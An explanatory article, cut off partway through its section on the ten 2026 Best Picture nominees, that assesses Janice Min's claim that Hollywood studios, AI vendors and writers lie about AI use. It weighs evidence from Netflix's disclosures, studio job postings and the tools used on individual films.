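# Janice Min's claim that Hollywood studios and creatives lie about AI use

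## What Janice Min said and what she based it on

Janice Min is an American journalist and the chief executive of Ankler Media, which publishes newsletters and podcasts about the film and television business. In February 2026 she told an interviewer that everyone in Hollywood was lying "just a little bit" about artificial intelligence. She said that studios use AI more than they admit, AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, and writers and other creative people pretend not to use it. She also said that every film nominated for Best Picture at that year's Academy Awards had used AI during production.

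Min edited the celebrity magazine Us Weekly in the 2000s and moved in 2010 to The Hollywood Reporter, then a struggling daily trade paper. She told Brian Morrissey on The Rebooting, a podcast about the media business, that she turned the paper into a glossy weekly with a website that drew 23 million visitors a month. The Ankler started as a newsletter that the journalist Richard Rushfield wrote alone. Min went into business with him, and in 2022 they took the company through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley programme that invests in start-ups.

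Protection against AI was a central issue in the 2023 strikes by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, and SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union. According to *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026), studios and creative workers have since moved from resistance towards cautious adoption.

### The interview

Min made her remarks on 18 February 2026 on media journalist Peter Kafka's podcast, Channels, and Business Insider reported them. According to No Film School's *Hollywood's AI Secret Is Out, According to Janice Min*, the two also discussed the coming sale of Warner Bros. and attitudes to Paramount, and Min saw a "Detroit vibe" setting in around Los Angeles. People she knew were sharing posts from workers in visual effects (VFX), the trade of making or altering images after filming, who were weeks away from losing their homes.

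Landymore quoted the AI passage at length in *Hollywood Is Lying to Everyone About How Much AI They're Using*, an article for the technology site Futurism. "Studios are lying about how much they're using it," Min said. The interviewer asked whether she meant more or less, and she answered, "Using it more." She then said AI companies "are lying about the capability of their products." She also accused creative people of "lying about the fact that they're not using it", which taken literally would mean that they don't use it. Her next sentence makes clear that she meant they do. She dared her listener to find a screenwriter staring at a blank page who was not also talking to Claude or ChatGPT, the chatbots from Anthropic and OpenAI.

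Then she turned to the Oscars. A year earlier *The Brutalist*, a Best Picture contender, had drawn heavy criticism after its makers confirmed that they had used AI on the lead actors' Hungarian accents. In 2026, Min said, "it is crickets". The Academy did not require producers to disclose their use of AI, which she described as "a don't ask, don't tell policy". She said "with some certainty" that every nominee had used AI in production.

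In the passages that Landymore and No Film School quote, Min gives no figures and names no studio, company or writer who has lied.

### Which AI, and what kind of lie

Landymore advised readers to treat all this with some scepticism, mainly because the term "AI" is so broad. Studios are probably using some form of it in post-production, he wrote, but the word can also describe many non-generative tools that existed long before ChatGPT. This seems to us the most important objection to Min's claim.

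Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or sound from a prompt or from examples. Chatbots that draft scenes and programs that make video clips from written descriptions are both generative AI. Machine-learning tools, more broadly, are software trained on data to do a set task, such as cleaning up dialogue or replacing one face with another. Editors and VFX houses have used such tools for years. Film scholar Daniel Binns likewise says in RMIT's *Oscars to prohibit AI-generated content, but most mainstream films already use it* that AI is already deeply embedded across many layers of film production.

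The line between the two is not clear. According to a Duke University page on AI in post-production, Dávid Jancsó, the editor of *The Brutalist*, supplied his own voice speaking Hungarian to a model from the company Respeecher, and the model then modified the accents of Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones. The software produced new sound from examples, so it fits the definition of generative AI. But it altered lines the actors had spoken themselves rather than generating a performance from a prompt. Someone who objects to AI actors may have no objection to this, while someone else may think it disqualifying.

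Min was aware of the problem before she spoke to Kafka. In an interview in late 2025, she wondered how much VFX work had long used "what would now be classified as AI tools", and said that some of these had "a branding problem". A group of filmmakers, executives and technologists who had been meeting privately since 2023 came to a similar view. Rushfield (2026) reports in *First Look* that their first public proposal was for Hollywood to stop treating all AI as the same thing, since the term had come to cover everything from a familiar post-production tool to a machine-generated performance that replaces an actor. They suggested a separate category, "Human Generative Workflows", for generative technology that stays under close human creative control.

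A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants someone else to believe. Much of what Min describes doesn't meet that definition. If the Academy doesn't ask about AI use and the producers don't mention it, nobody has lied. Whether the producers' silence is wrong depends on whether they had a duty to tell anyone.

People can also mislead with a true statement by answering a narrower question than the one they were asked. Suppose a reporter asks a producer whether a film used AI, and the producer replies that no shot in it came from an image generator. That may be accurate even if a chatbot summarised the script and AI software repaired the dialogue. Even a plain "no" can have this problem. In the late 2025 interview, the host asked Min how she kept up with so many new films and shows, and whether she ran anything through an AI to speed up the process. She said "No," but that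 doesn't establish that she never uses a chatbot, because the host asked only about keeping up with films and shows.

"Undisclosed use" here means AI use that someone with an interest in knowing (an audience, a union, an employer or an awards voter) did not hear about, whether or not anyone lied. Min's limited evidence points to undisclosed use much more than to lies.

### What would settle each claim

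Showing that a studio understates its AI use requires comparing what the studio and its contractors actually used with what the studio said publicly about the same production or period. Min is right if studios regularly report less use than there was. Heavy use with no public account at all would be undisclosed use, which is a weaker charge. She would be wrong if studios described their use accurately or exaggerated it. Exaggeration is plausible because Min herself said in 2025 that studios were making "anticipatory layoffs" in the belief that AI would save their bottom line, and an executive who wants investors to believe this has a reason to overstate how much AI the studio uses.

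For the AI companies, the comparison is between what a company said its product could do and what paying customers got out of it at the time. These products change within months, so a claim that was false in February 2026 may have come true by the autumn, but it would still have been false when the company made it. The comparison is also difficult because a company can give a wildly inflated impression with a well-chosen demonstration, without saying anything false.

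The charge against writers and other creative people is true only if they both use AI and deny it. Even evidence of near-universal use would establish only the first part. A screenwriter who talks to ChatGPT every morning but has never been asked about it hasn't lied. Taken literally, Min's dare is also a claim about all screenwriters, so a single one who doesn't use AI would refute it, though it seems fairer to read her as meaning most.

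Landymore doubted even that. He argued that artists tend to oppose AI strongly, as the strikes showed, so it is hard to believe that most screenwriters use chatbots. We don't find this persuasive, because strong disapproval among colleagues would lead people who use a tool to keep quiet about it. The hostility Landymore cites therefore fits Min's account about as well as his own.

The statement about Best Picture is a factual claim about ten films, not an accusation of lying, and a single nominee that used no AI would make it false. Whether it is true depends on what counts as AI. If any machine-learning tool counts, at any point in a "production process" that may include sound, editing, effects and scheduling, the claim is very likely true, and Landymore more or less accepts it. If only generative AI counts, it is a bold claim that needs evidence for each film.

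### How the claim developed

Something close to Min's February claim had already appeared in her own publication, The Ankler, in the autumn of 2025, after OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2. The column *Our Close Encounters of the AI Kind* carried a subheading asking why Hollywood's leaders were "suspiciously quiet". It also quoted Erik Barmack, a producer who writes about AI for The Ankler, saying that few people in Hollywood admitted their growing dependence on such tools.

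Min had made the claim in full by the week after Thanksgiving 2025. In Masters of Scale's *Hollywood’s AI rampage*, an episode of the business podcast Rapid Response, the host Bob Safian credited her with saying that everyone in Hollywood was lying about AI just a little bit, and went through the studios, the vendors and the writers in turn. He guessed that the studios lied because they were worried about the unions, and the vendors because they wanted to sell.

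Min discussed only writers. She said that using AI in Los Angeles was "a little bit like being a Trump supporter", in that you might find some like-minded people but would not say it out loud for fear of angering others. "I would venture to say, 98% of writers have ChatGPT on their device," she said. She found the appeal easy to understand, since many writers work alone at home or in coffee shops and the chatbot serves as "a thought partner".

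The 98% is a guess, and Min phrased it as one. It covers only whether writers have ChatGPT, which they could have on their phones and use for recipes. Less than three months later she made a much stronger claim, that one could hardly find a screenwriter at a blank page who was not talking to a chatbot. We know of nothing she learned in between that would justify the change. The nearest thing to an observation in the 2025 interview came from Barmack, who had told readers that people in the business now said "run this through GPT-5" (then OpenAI's newest model) about scripts and story bibles, the documents that set out a television series' guiding principles.

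Barmack is also the most likely source for Min's statement about Best Picture. His Ankler column *The Oscars' AI Lie* is subtitled "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the phrase Min used with Kafka. The column is undated, but it discusses the 2026 nominations, and its place in *Reel AI*, The Ankler's index of his columns, suggests that it came out shortly before her interview. Barmack wrote that AI-assisted tools were "likely used" on one of the two favourites, *One Battle After Another*, for jobs such as dialogue cleanup, sound balancing and stabilising the picture. The film's representative did not respond to a request for comment. For the other favourite, *Sinners*, he named a specific tool, REVIZE, which uses machine learning to replace faces and helped Michael B. Jordan play twins.

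So for the two front-runners he had one named tool and one reasonable inference, both concerning machine-learning tools in the broad sense. This is decent evidence that AI in some form is everywhere in film production, but very little evidence that the nominees used generative AI, which is what many readers will have taken Min to mean.

Min discussed the subject again in March 2026, just before the Oscars, in Masters of Scale's *The Oscars 2026 mark a big shift for Hollywood*. Safian reminded her of her remark about lying and attributed the lying to stigma. Min neither repeated nor retracted the remark. She said people had been using "AI" as a "catchall bogeyman" for technology that would replace jobs, and that some companies were helping productions without aiming to replace jobs. Earlier in the conversation, while discussing a viral AI video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting, she had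 said that use of Sora 2 "fell off a cliff". She called such video generators "toys" and thought fewer people had adopted them than the industry had feared or the makers had expected.

This fits her charge that AI companies oversell, but it fits less well with the idea that Hollywood secretly uses a lot of AI, unless that use is mainly chatbots and post-production software. She probably meant those tools, but she did not say so in February.

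By the day of the Oscars, other people were repeating Min's claim. PetaPixel's *What Hollywood is Hiding Heading into the Oscars* (2026), published that day, quoted her, found it "hard to disagree", and compared the contest to the 1988 Olympic 100 metres final, in which most of the runners had doping violations at some point in their careers. The article gives a plausible reason for silence about AI use, which is what had happened to *The Brutalist*. But on whether the nominees had used AI, it offers only "I believe" and "I suspect", so it should not count as independent evidence for Min's claim.

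### How much weight Min's word can bear

Min is unusually well placed to hear what Hollywood executives say in private. She told Morrissey that when she first looked into Rushfield's newsletter, its subscribers included Oscar winners and "pretty much every CEO" in entertainment. She was describing her own product, but Mediaite's *Janice Min on The Ankler, Major Upheavals in Hollywood* also names David Zaslav, the head of Warner Bros. Discovery, as a keen reader.

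In August 2026 Rushfield disclosed that he and Min had also attended private AI meetings that the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, had organised since November 2023. The meetings were off the record and included Oscar-winning filmmakers, well-known actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. The Ankler's *Hollywood's Secret AI Plan; Disney's 'Edgy' Tinker Bell Era; DGA v. WGA* (2026) adds that Min and Rushfield sometimes moderated.

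We are unsure what to make of this. It suggests that Min was more likely to be repeating what she had heard from people who would know, but it also means that she could not name them, so nobody outside the meetings can check. It also makes her a participant in the industry's argument about AI as well as a reporter of it, and she was keeping quiet about the meetings herself.

She also has a commercial interest in the claim. The Ankler lives on subscriptions, advertising and events, and Barmack's AI column is for paying subscribers. The headlines in its index include "Anthropic Is a $350 Billion Problem for Hollywood About to Strike" and "Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?" The Ankler gains if readers believe that a lot of AI activity is hidden. It also has a tie to the technology industry through Y Combinator, which put in an initial $500,000. According to Adweek's *Janice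 Min*, a speaker's biography, investors valued The Ankler at $20 million in 2022. But the claim could also hurt the business, because the people Min accused of lying, even "just a little bit", are her readers, and some of them presumably pay for the advertising.

We think Min is a good witness to how people in Hollywood talk about AI when they don't expect to be quoted, but her quantities are unreliable. She uses "98%", "every single" and "I dare you" as figures of speech. Her charge against the studios may also have become outdated faster than her other claims. By July 2026, Agence France-Presse was reporting that Hollywood was partnering with AI start-ups and using the technology in its productions "more and more openly" (*A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI*, The Citizen, 2026).

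## Where studios use AI and what they say about it

Outside companies do much of the work on a film, on jobs that no viewer would notice, and a studio can only admit to AI use that it knows about. If studios use AI more than they say, as Min claims, part of the reason may be that they don't know about all of it.

### From script to trailer

AI now turns up at every stage of production, but only some of the tools are generative, and viewers could spot even fewer of them. In rough terms, the pattern looks like this:

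| Stage | Typical use | Generative? | Could a viewer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script breakdown, schedule, budget | Drafting lists and plans | Yes, if a chatbot does it | No |
| Storyboards and previsualisation | Pictures of shots, costumes and sets | Usually | No |
| Virtual sets | Backgrounds behind live actors | Yes | Sometimes |
| Editing and colour | Correcting colour, reframing, adding missing shots | Only the new shots | Rarely |
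| Sound | Cleaning dialogue, separating or altering voices | Altered voices, mostly | Rarely |
| VFX | Cutting out figures, crowds, younger faces, destruction | Mixed | Sometimes |
| Dubbing | Translated speech and matching lips | Yes | Often |
| Marketing | Local versions of promotional material, audience analysis | Mixed | Sometimes |

Before filming, staff go through the script and list the actors, props, locations and effects that each scene needs, then use the list to build the schedule and budget. A chatbot can draft these documents, though none of the text reaches the screen. Some producers also use AI to help them decide which screenplays to make. Little public evidence shows how common this is at the big studios. A Los Angeles Times survey of job postings, quoted in Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*, found that in June 2026 Amazon was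 advertising jobs in automating operations and in classifying content with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These postings don't show that anyone gave a script to a model.

Storyboards are drawings of planned shots, and previsualisation turns them into a rough version of the scene. Image generators suit both jobs because the pictures only need to be good enough to plan from. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, notes that Martin Scorsese backed an AI image start-up and used its product to storyboard his new film. The makers of Netflix's *Billionaires' Bunker* used generative AI to preview wardrobe and sets, according to Particle.news' *Netflix Sets ‘All In’ Push on Generative AI*. Audiences never see these pictures, though they influence which costumes appear on screen.

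AI can generate the background of a scene during filming. The crew of *The Mandalorian* films actors in front of huge screens, but the images take months to render in advance. For *The Old Stories: Moses*, a biblical series on Amazon Prime Video, the company Innovative Dreams generated backgrounds almost in real time, so the crew could change the time of day or add people in the distance. "We prepped it in three weeks, and shot it in a week," the company's chief executive, Jon Erwin, told an industry conference, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*. Erwin is selling this process, so his figures are partly a pitch, but subscribers can judge the backgrounds for themselves. The first feature film his company made this way, *Young Washington*, had grossed more than $40 million by July 2026, double its production budget, according to Agence France-Presse.

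InterPositive, which Netflix bought from the actor and director Ben Affleck, adjusts colours, applies effects and reframes shots in existing footage, according to Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026). Affleck also wanted the tools to fix lighting and generate missing shots. Correcting a shot's colour is ordinary machine learning, while generating a shot that nobody filmed is generative AI. A studio that says only that it uses InterPositive therefore hasn't revealed which kind it used.

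In sound, too, some work need not involve generative AI, such as cleaning up dialogue, but altering an accent does. Respeecher's software did this in *The Brutalist*, and Hannan adds that the makers of *Emilia Pérez* used the company's technology to extend a lead actress's vocal range. In June 2026 Skywalker Sound, a Disney company, seemed to be recruiting people to build its own models for soundtracks, for separating voices and for "voice transfer", which applies one speaker's tone and pitch to new material. Few viewers could hear any of this. The public learned that *The Brutalist* had used the software because the film's editor mentioned it to a technology publication.

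VFX has the longest history with AI and the widest range of uses. The makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used software from the AI company Runway to automate some of the rotoscoping, the routine job of tracing a figure through live-action footage so that artists can add computer imagery around it. The film came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and drew little criticism for using AI. According to Fast Company Middle East, Disney-owned Marvel made AI replicas of extras for the backgrounds of *WandaVision* in 2021 and later generated the opening titles of *Secret Invasion* with a customised version of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

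Viewers can often see that a shot contains an effect without being able to tell whether AI produced it, so they may well be wrong when they blame AI for an ugly shot. In *Here*, Tom Hanks plays a man from high school to old age. Perkins Coie's *For Hollywood, AI Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a Hollywood Reporter article that the law firm reposted, describes two monitors on the set for each shot that made him younger. One showed what the cameras were recording. The other showed Hanks at a different age in real time, with the help of a generative tool from the VFX company Metaphysic. Viewers can tell that Hanks has been made younger, but older computer graphics could have produced a similar illusion. Hannan says that AI and computer graphics are becoming hard to separate in general, because artists use AI to speed up computer graphics work.

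AI is more noticeable in dubbing, since the audience hears a voice that didn't come from the actor's mouth. In May 2024, PetaPixel's *Hollywood Has Embraced AI But is ‘Scared’ to Admit it Publicly* described studios using AI dubs with matching lip movements in several languages, sometimes based on the original actor's performance. It suggested that dubbing and subtitling jobs in Europe "may already be as good as dead", which was probably premature. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times found signs that Disney, Netflix and Amazon were still building repeatable AI processes for dubbing, VFX, animation and sound.

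Marketing gets much less attention from critics of AI. Netflix told shareholders in 2025 that it was using AI to adapt promotional material for different languages and to test new ad formats, according to ETCentric's *Netflix Highlights Tech and Innovation in Q3 Earnings Report* (2025). Job postings suggest that Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony were also using AI for marketing, distribution and audience analysis. In a use more visible to viewers, the streaming service Peacock introduced an AI avatar of the television personality Andy Cohen, according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026).

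A studio could honestly report very different amounts of AI use depending on what it counts. If it counted every storyboard and automated cut-out, it would probably have to list almost its whole output, but the list would be much shorter if it counted only generated images in the finished film.

### Who knows

When a reporter asks a studio whether a film used AI, the person who answers may not know. Suppose an artist at a small effects company has to remove a microphone from forty shots and uses an AI tool to fill in the wall behind it. The artist's supervisor sees forty clean shots and may not ask how they were made. If a larger VFX company subcontracted the job, its staff see even less of the process, and the producer sees only a delivery and an invoice.

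Studios have largely outsourced VFX to companies around the world (Vanity Fair, 2025), so long chains of subcontractors are normal. In *Everyone Is Already Using AI (and Hiding It)*, an investigation for New York magazine and its culture site, Vulture, Shapiro (2025) put the number of AI studios operating in Hollywood at nearly 100 and argued that generative video was more embedded in the business than people might realise. Subcontracting, confidentiality terms and human artists' reworking of the software's output all obscure where AI was used.

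Confidentiality terms stop people who know about AI use from telling outsiders. Netflix's help site for production partners lists "Confidentiality & NDA Obligations" among its top articles, along with its guidance on generative AI. An artist on a Netflix series may therefore have to report AI use to Netflix but be barred from mentioning it to a journalist. Studios had such terms long before generative AI, mainly to protect plots and unreleased footage, so they aren't evidence that anyone set out to hide AI use, even though they have that effect.

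Reworking is harder to deal with because it changes the honest answer about who made an image. If an artist paints over a generated image until little of the original remains, a producer can say that a human made the picture, and a critic can say that AI did. AI can also rework human art. For *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short film made with Google, the director Connie He and her team animated the frames themselves, then applied a painterly style using custom models she had trained on it. She told TheWrap that this probably cost more than animating the film traditionally. She was open about the process, but probably no one could have worked it out by watching the film.

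TheWrap's *AI Is Still a Dirty Word in Hollywood. That’s the Problem* reports that an executive at an AI start-up, who didn't want to be named, said in 2025 that a few well-known actors were already working on projects involving AI but didn't want to discuss it for fear of a backlash. The article also cites Shapiro's piece, in which the actor Natasha Lyonne asked why she shouldn't use AI if all the major studios were using it. Lyonne had her own AI film to defend, which gave her a motive to believe that everyone else was using it too.

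In August 2025 Netflix published guidance asking production partners to tell it what generative AI they intended to use. The guidance consists largely of five conditions, which Willison (2025) and TVBEurope reproduce. The output must not copy identifiable features of other people's work. The tools must not store production material or train on it, and should run in a secure environment where possible. Generated material must be temporary and stay out of the finished programme. Partners must not use the tools to replace performances or union-covered work without consent. A partner who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of these must consult a Netflix contact, because the use may need written approval.

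Netflix requires written approval in advance for some uses of AI, regardless of the partner's own view. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* lists altering a character or performance, putting any generated material in the final product, and materially affecting union work. Netflix generally accepts AI for coming up with ideas. The rules also cover "partner vendors". In *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, TV Technology interpreted this to mean that the rules might apply to post-production subcontractors.

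Under Netflix's conditions, the artist in the microphone example has to report using the tool, because the generated piece of wall stays in the film. But the artist may not think of the tool as generative AI, or may not have read guidance that Netflix addressed to a company two contracts away. Mark Lezama, a copyright lawyer at Knobbe Martens, said the rules' effectiveness would depend on whether partners complied. Even if they all did, they would only have to tell Netflix, since the conditions don't require anyone to tell the audience.

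### What Netflix has disclosed

Netflix has said more about its use of AI than any of the traditional studios, so it is the best test of whether Min's charge holds for a company that discusses its AI use publicly. In July 2025 its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos discussed the use of generative AI in *El Eternauta* (*The Eternaut*), an Argentine science-fiction series, where it had helped produce a shot of a collapsing building. His openness and enthusiasm surprised analysts, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*.

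The partner guidance followed a few weeks later. *Netflix wants its partners to follow these rules when using gen AI* linked the guidance to an embarrassment the year before, when viewers of the true-crime documentary *What Jennifer Did* noticed what seemed to be AI-generated images in place of archive photographs. Unlike in the microphone case, the audience spotted the apparent AI use, and it mattered a great deal because people watch documentaries expecting to see what really happened.

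By October 2025 Netflix was telling investors that it was "all in" on generative AI. Digital Watch's *Netflix goes ‘all in’ on generative AI as entertainment industry remains divided* summarises the letter and the call in which it said so. Netflix's examples now included *Happy Gilmore 2*, whose makers had used AI to make actors look younger, and *Billionaires' Bunker*. All this was public four months before Min's interview.

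Netflix bought InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking startup, in March 2026, as Hollywood's unions were starting new contract talks. Affleck had founded the company in 2022 under the name Fin Bone LLC and had never publicly acknowledged it, according to The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026). All 16 InterPositive employees moved to Netflix, Roseveare reported in *Netflix acquires Affleck’s InterPositive* (2026). Netflix didn't disclose the price. People familiar with the deal told Bloomberg it could be worth as much as $600 million, with a lower initial cash payment and more for the owners if the company met certain targets (*Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million*, 2026). Agence France-Presse later gave the price as $587 million.

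Affleck's four years of secrecy about his company do not strongly support Min's claim. Start-ups often operate in secret to keep their ideas from competitors, and he announced the company himself once it had a buyer. Netflix's purchase is better evidence that it takes these tools seriously than that anyone lied about them.

Netflix made the largest disclosure on 16 July 2026, when it wrote in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its creative partners had used "GenAI workflows" in roughly 300 titles that year, mostly in post-production. It named three: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States. Their makers had used generative tools for enhanced crowds, historical battles and wide establishing shots. Netflix added that some productions would otherwise have had to leave out key shots and sequences.

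That is a large jump from the handful of titles Netflix had mentioned the previous October. Some of the growth must be real, and Netflix describes its use as "scaling quickly" in the letter. But Netflix is unlikely to have gone from three or four productions to 300 in nine months. It probably had at least dozens in late 2025 and mentioned the ones that made good examples. That wouldn't make its earlier statements false, because it didn't present those examples as a complete list. It does suggest that when Min spoke in February, even the studio most open about its AI use was using generative AI far more widely than outsiders could tell.

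Netflix didn't define a GenAI workflow when it gave the figure of 300, so the count could include a series whose designer generated a few sketches and threw them away. It also gave no total for comparison, and the count presumably depends on partners reporting their use correctly. The number of titles with generated images on screen could be much lower than 300, and the number on which somebody used generative AI at all could be higher.

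### Deals and job advertisements

The other companies have mostly disclosed their interest in AI through business deals. Lionsgate took a stake in Runway in early June 2026, and the two planned to develop projects together. Days later Google invested in A24, the independent studio, in what The Peak called an AI partnership. Disney had already made a deal with OpenAI. These announcements show that a company wants to use AI, or wants to look as though it does, but not which films it has used AI on.

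Amazon has been more specific. Its film studio, Amazon MGM, hosted the 2026 edition of AI on the Lot, the conference where Erwin spoke, and announced three projects there for its GenAI Creators' Fund. The fund gives film-makers access to Project Nara, Amazon's AI production platform. The animator Jorge R. Gutierrez, who was behind one of the projects, withdrew two days later after an angry reaction online. According to Hannan, Amazon is also releasing several children's programmes generated entirely by AI.

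The best evidence on the studios that say less about using AI is the Los Angeles Times survey. The Los Angeles Times used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to collect hundreds of job postings in late June 2026. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised the article, lists the companies as Disney, Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros., Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM. More than one in ten of the postings were probably related to AI. Semafor noted that Netflix was looking for a "Manager, Generative Workflows". Disney wanted researchers with doctorates to study computer graphics and AI for Disney and Pixar films, and its effects company Industrial Light & Magic wanted supervisors to explore AI and develop new ways of working.

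Agence France-Presse reported in July that the five traditional studios (Paramount, Universal, Sony, Disney and Warner Bros.) were "officially" on the sidelines of the shift to AI. That description is hard to reconcile with Disney's recruitment and with what Marvel had been doing since 2021. It fits the other four studios better, because their job postings pointed to marketing and analysis rather than creative work. Of those four, it fits Universal less well, because Universal has the same parent company as Peacock, which has an avatar of Andy Cohen.

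One in ten is still a weak measure of AI use. A job posting shows what a company wants to do, and some of these jobs were for defending studios against AI. Three of the Disney jobs concerned content security, including piracy, watermarking and the assessment of AI tools. None of the postings was for building AI that writes scripts or replaces actors, the uses Hollywood's unions fear most. The hiring is also hard to call secret, since the studios advertised it on the open web. Yoland Yan, who co-founded ComfyUI, a company that helps studios manage AI tools, said many studios were recruiting for AI work but "never talk about it in public". He is in a position to know, but he also gains if hesitant customers believe their rivals have already started using AI.

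### Investors and audiences

Netflix emphasises different things to the public and to its shareholders. When it bought Ben Affleck's AI company, InterPositive, it told the public that innovation should serve storytellers and the creative process. In a video released with the announcement, Affleck said that the tools "take out all the logistical, difficult, technical stuff" that gets in the way of film-making, as Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) reported. Four months later, Netflix told shareholders that generative AI was delivering better work "more quickly and at a lower cost than traditional methods". Sarandos's main example was *The American Experiment*, which has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, according to TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year*. Fortune (2026) reported that Netflix had made those minutes twice as fast and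 at half the cost.

These statements are compatible. A tool can take drudgery out of film-making and also save money, partly because studios pay people to do the drudgery. But a viewer who had heard only about the drudgery would not have learned about the savings or guessed that the titles numbered in the hundreds.

The difference arises because investors facing slowing growth and high costs want to hear about cheaper production, which audiences and crews have little reason to want. Netflix's quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 16% to 13%, and it forecast 12% for the next quarter. Its content was due to cost about $20 billion, and its shares fell by as much as 9% after it published the results. The Los Angeles Times found that companies hesitated to describe their use of generative AI in film production partly because they feared a backlash from consumers and unions.

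Netflix published the letter about the 300 titles for anyone to read and promised a live interview with its executives on YouTube the same day, but the news reached many viewers as a scandal. TechRadar's *Netflix has admitted to using AI on '300 movies and shows'* (2026) called the announcement shocking and wrote that the website Kotaku had "obtained" the letter, as if someone had leaked it. Subscribers can fairly complain that they shouldn't have to read a financial report to learn how a series was made, but not that Netflix hid the total. Netflix had named only about 1% of the titles, so subscribers still couldn't learn from the letter what the rest were.

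Companies face legal penalties for misleading shareholders, which is some reason to trust Netflix's figure of 300. But "GenAI workflows" is a vague category, so a company can use it to look more advanced than it is without saying anything false. If Netflix stretched the definition to please investors, it overstated its AI use in July, the opposite of what Min described in February.

### Has any studio denied it falsely?

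No clear example of a studio knowingly denying or understating its AI use had become public by December 2026, though some cases came close.

The comedy *Stop! That! Train!* faced calls for a boycott in 2026 after an early viewer wrote on the film site Letterboxd that some shots looked like AI, and claimed that the film credited its visual effects to Acme AI, an AI effects company. Its director, Adam Shankman, replied that there were "ZERO shots conceived by AI" and that every shot "was made by human hands". Hannan calls this reply carefully worded, which seems right. The first half would be true if people conceived the shots and software rendered them. The second half is harder to reconcile with the work of an AI effects company, unless "human hands" includes hands operating AI tools. But nobody has shown publicly what Acme AI did on the film, and Shankman is a director, not a studio. His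 statement may well mislead people, and could be false, but it doesn't prove Min's point.

The evidence that *What Jennifer Did* used AI is the look of its images. In HBO Max's *True Detective: Night Country*, viewers spotted AI-generated posters in the background of one scene. Both are examples of undisclosed use, whether or not anyone denied it, because the makers showed the images without comment. This was potentially serious in *What Jennifer Did*, a documentary, because the images appeared to stand in for evidence.

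Claims that a project was the first to use AI might also be false. More than a year after the documentary *What Jennifer Did*, TheWrap described *El Eternauta* as the first Netflix project to use generative AI to augment visual effects. If the documentary's images were generated, *El Eternauta* wasn't the first Netflix title to contain generated material. But TheWrap's narrower claim would still be true, because still photographs in a documentary aren't usually considered visual effects.

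According to TechFeed, the studios have said since the 2023 strikes that they are not yet using AI to replace humans completely. This may be the nearest thing to a general denial. The job postings and Netflix's examples are consistent with it. Amazon's fully generated children's programmes are harder to reconcile with it, although people presumably still planned and supervised them. A studio could use AI on every film it made without contradicting the statement.

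The lack of exposed lies is some, though not very strong, evidence that studios prefer silence to lying. Outsiders can rarely prove that a denial was false, because the people with proof are under confidentiality terms and the software often leaves nothing visible on screen. *The Brutalist* became a scandal only because someone on the film volunteered information about its use of AI. A false denial about rotoscoping or dialogue repair would probably never come out. Silence would also be the sensible choice for a studio that wanted to mislead people, since it is less risky than lying and works nearly as well.

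### How open studios had become by late 2026

Complaints about secrecy over AI were already common when Min made hers. PetaPixel ran a headline in May 2024 about Hollywood being "scared" to admit its use of AI, and Shapiro ran one in June 2025 about everyone hiding it. Much of the change afterwards was that powerful people became more willing to be publicly associated with AI. George Lucas compared rejecting it to choosing a horse and buggy over a car, and Scorsese put his name to an AI company. At AI on the Lot in 2025, studios talked about adopting AI. A year later, many of the people TheWrap's reporter met there were discussing projects that were already out or soon would be.

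By October, producers were speaking publicly about how much money AI saved them, according to Фильм Про's *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ* ("Hollywood stops being afraid of AI"), a Russian summary of a feature in the trade magazine Variety. Audiences remained much less keen on AI. The private meetings that Min attended became public in August, after growing into an event with 120 participants, Rushfield reported.

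Companies were open about AI roughly to the extent that it served their interests. Netflix and Amazon, which are technology companies as well as studios, had investors to impress and their own tools to promote. Lionsgate and A24 had partners who wanted publicity. The older studios had less to gain and said less, though job postings revealed that some of them were using AI. People who spoke to the Los Angeles Times still compared AI to cosmetic surgery, because few admit to using it even though everyone knows it is used.

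Almost all of the new openness covered companies, tools and totals. In December 2026, a viewer could easily find out that Netflix used generative AI in its productions, but for most titles could not find out whether Netflix had used it, or on which shots.

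## Whether every 2026 Best Picture nominee used AI, and what the Academy asks

Min said that all ten Best Picture nominees had used AI: *Bugonia*, *F1*, *Frankenstein*, *Hamnet*, *Marty Supreme*, *One Battle After Another*, *The Secret Agent*, *Sentimental Value*, *Sinners* and *Train Dreams*. *One Battle After Another* won on 15 March 2026 (Coyle, 2026, *I wrote this movie for my kids to say sorry*). One of the ten is on record as having used a specific AI tool. For most of the others, it is unclear whether AI was used.

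### The ten films

The best-documented case is *Sinners*. According to Erik Barmack's column in The Ankler, REVIZE, a face-replacement toolset from Rising Sun Pictures, helped Michael B. Jordan play twins. The Academy nominated Jordan for Best Actor for the performance. Barmack also reported that people in the business "simply assumed" the film had used AI in planning and post-production too.

He only inferred that *One Battle After Another* used routine tools such as dialogue cleanup, and nobody from the film has confirmed it. The representative did not reply, but that means little, because representatives ignore many questions that have harmless answers.

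PetaPixel pointed out that *One Battle After Another*, *Sinners* and *Marty Supreme* were shot mostly on film. That has little bearing on whether they used AI, because film-makers scan the negative and do the rest of the work on computers. *Sinners*, for example, used both film stock and machine learning.

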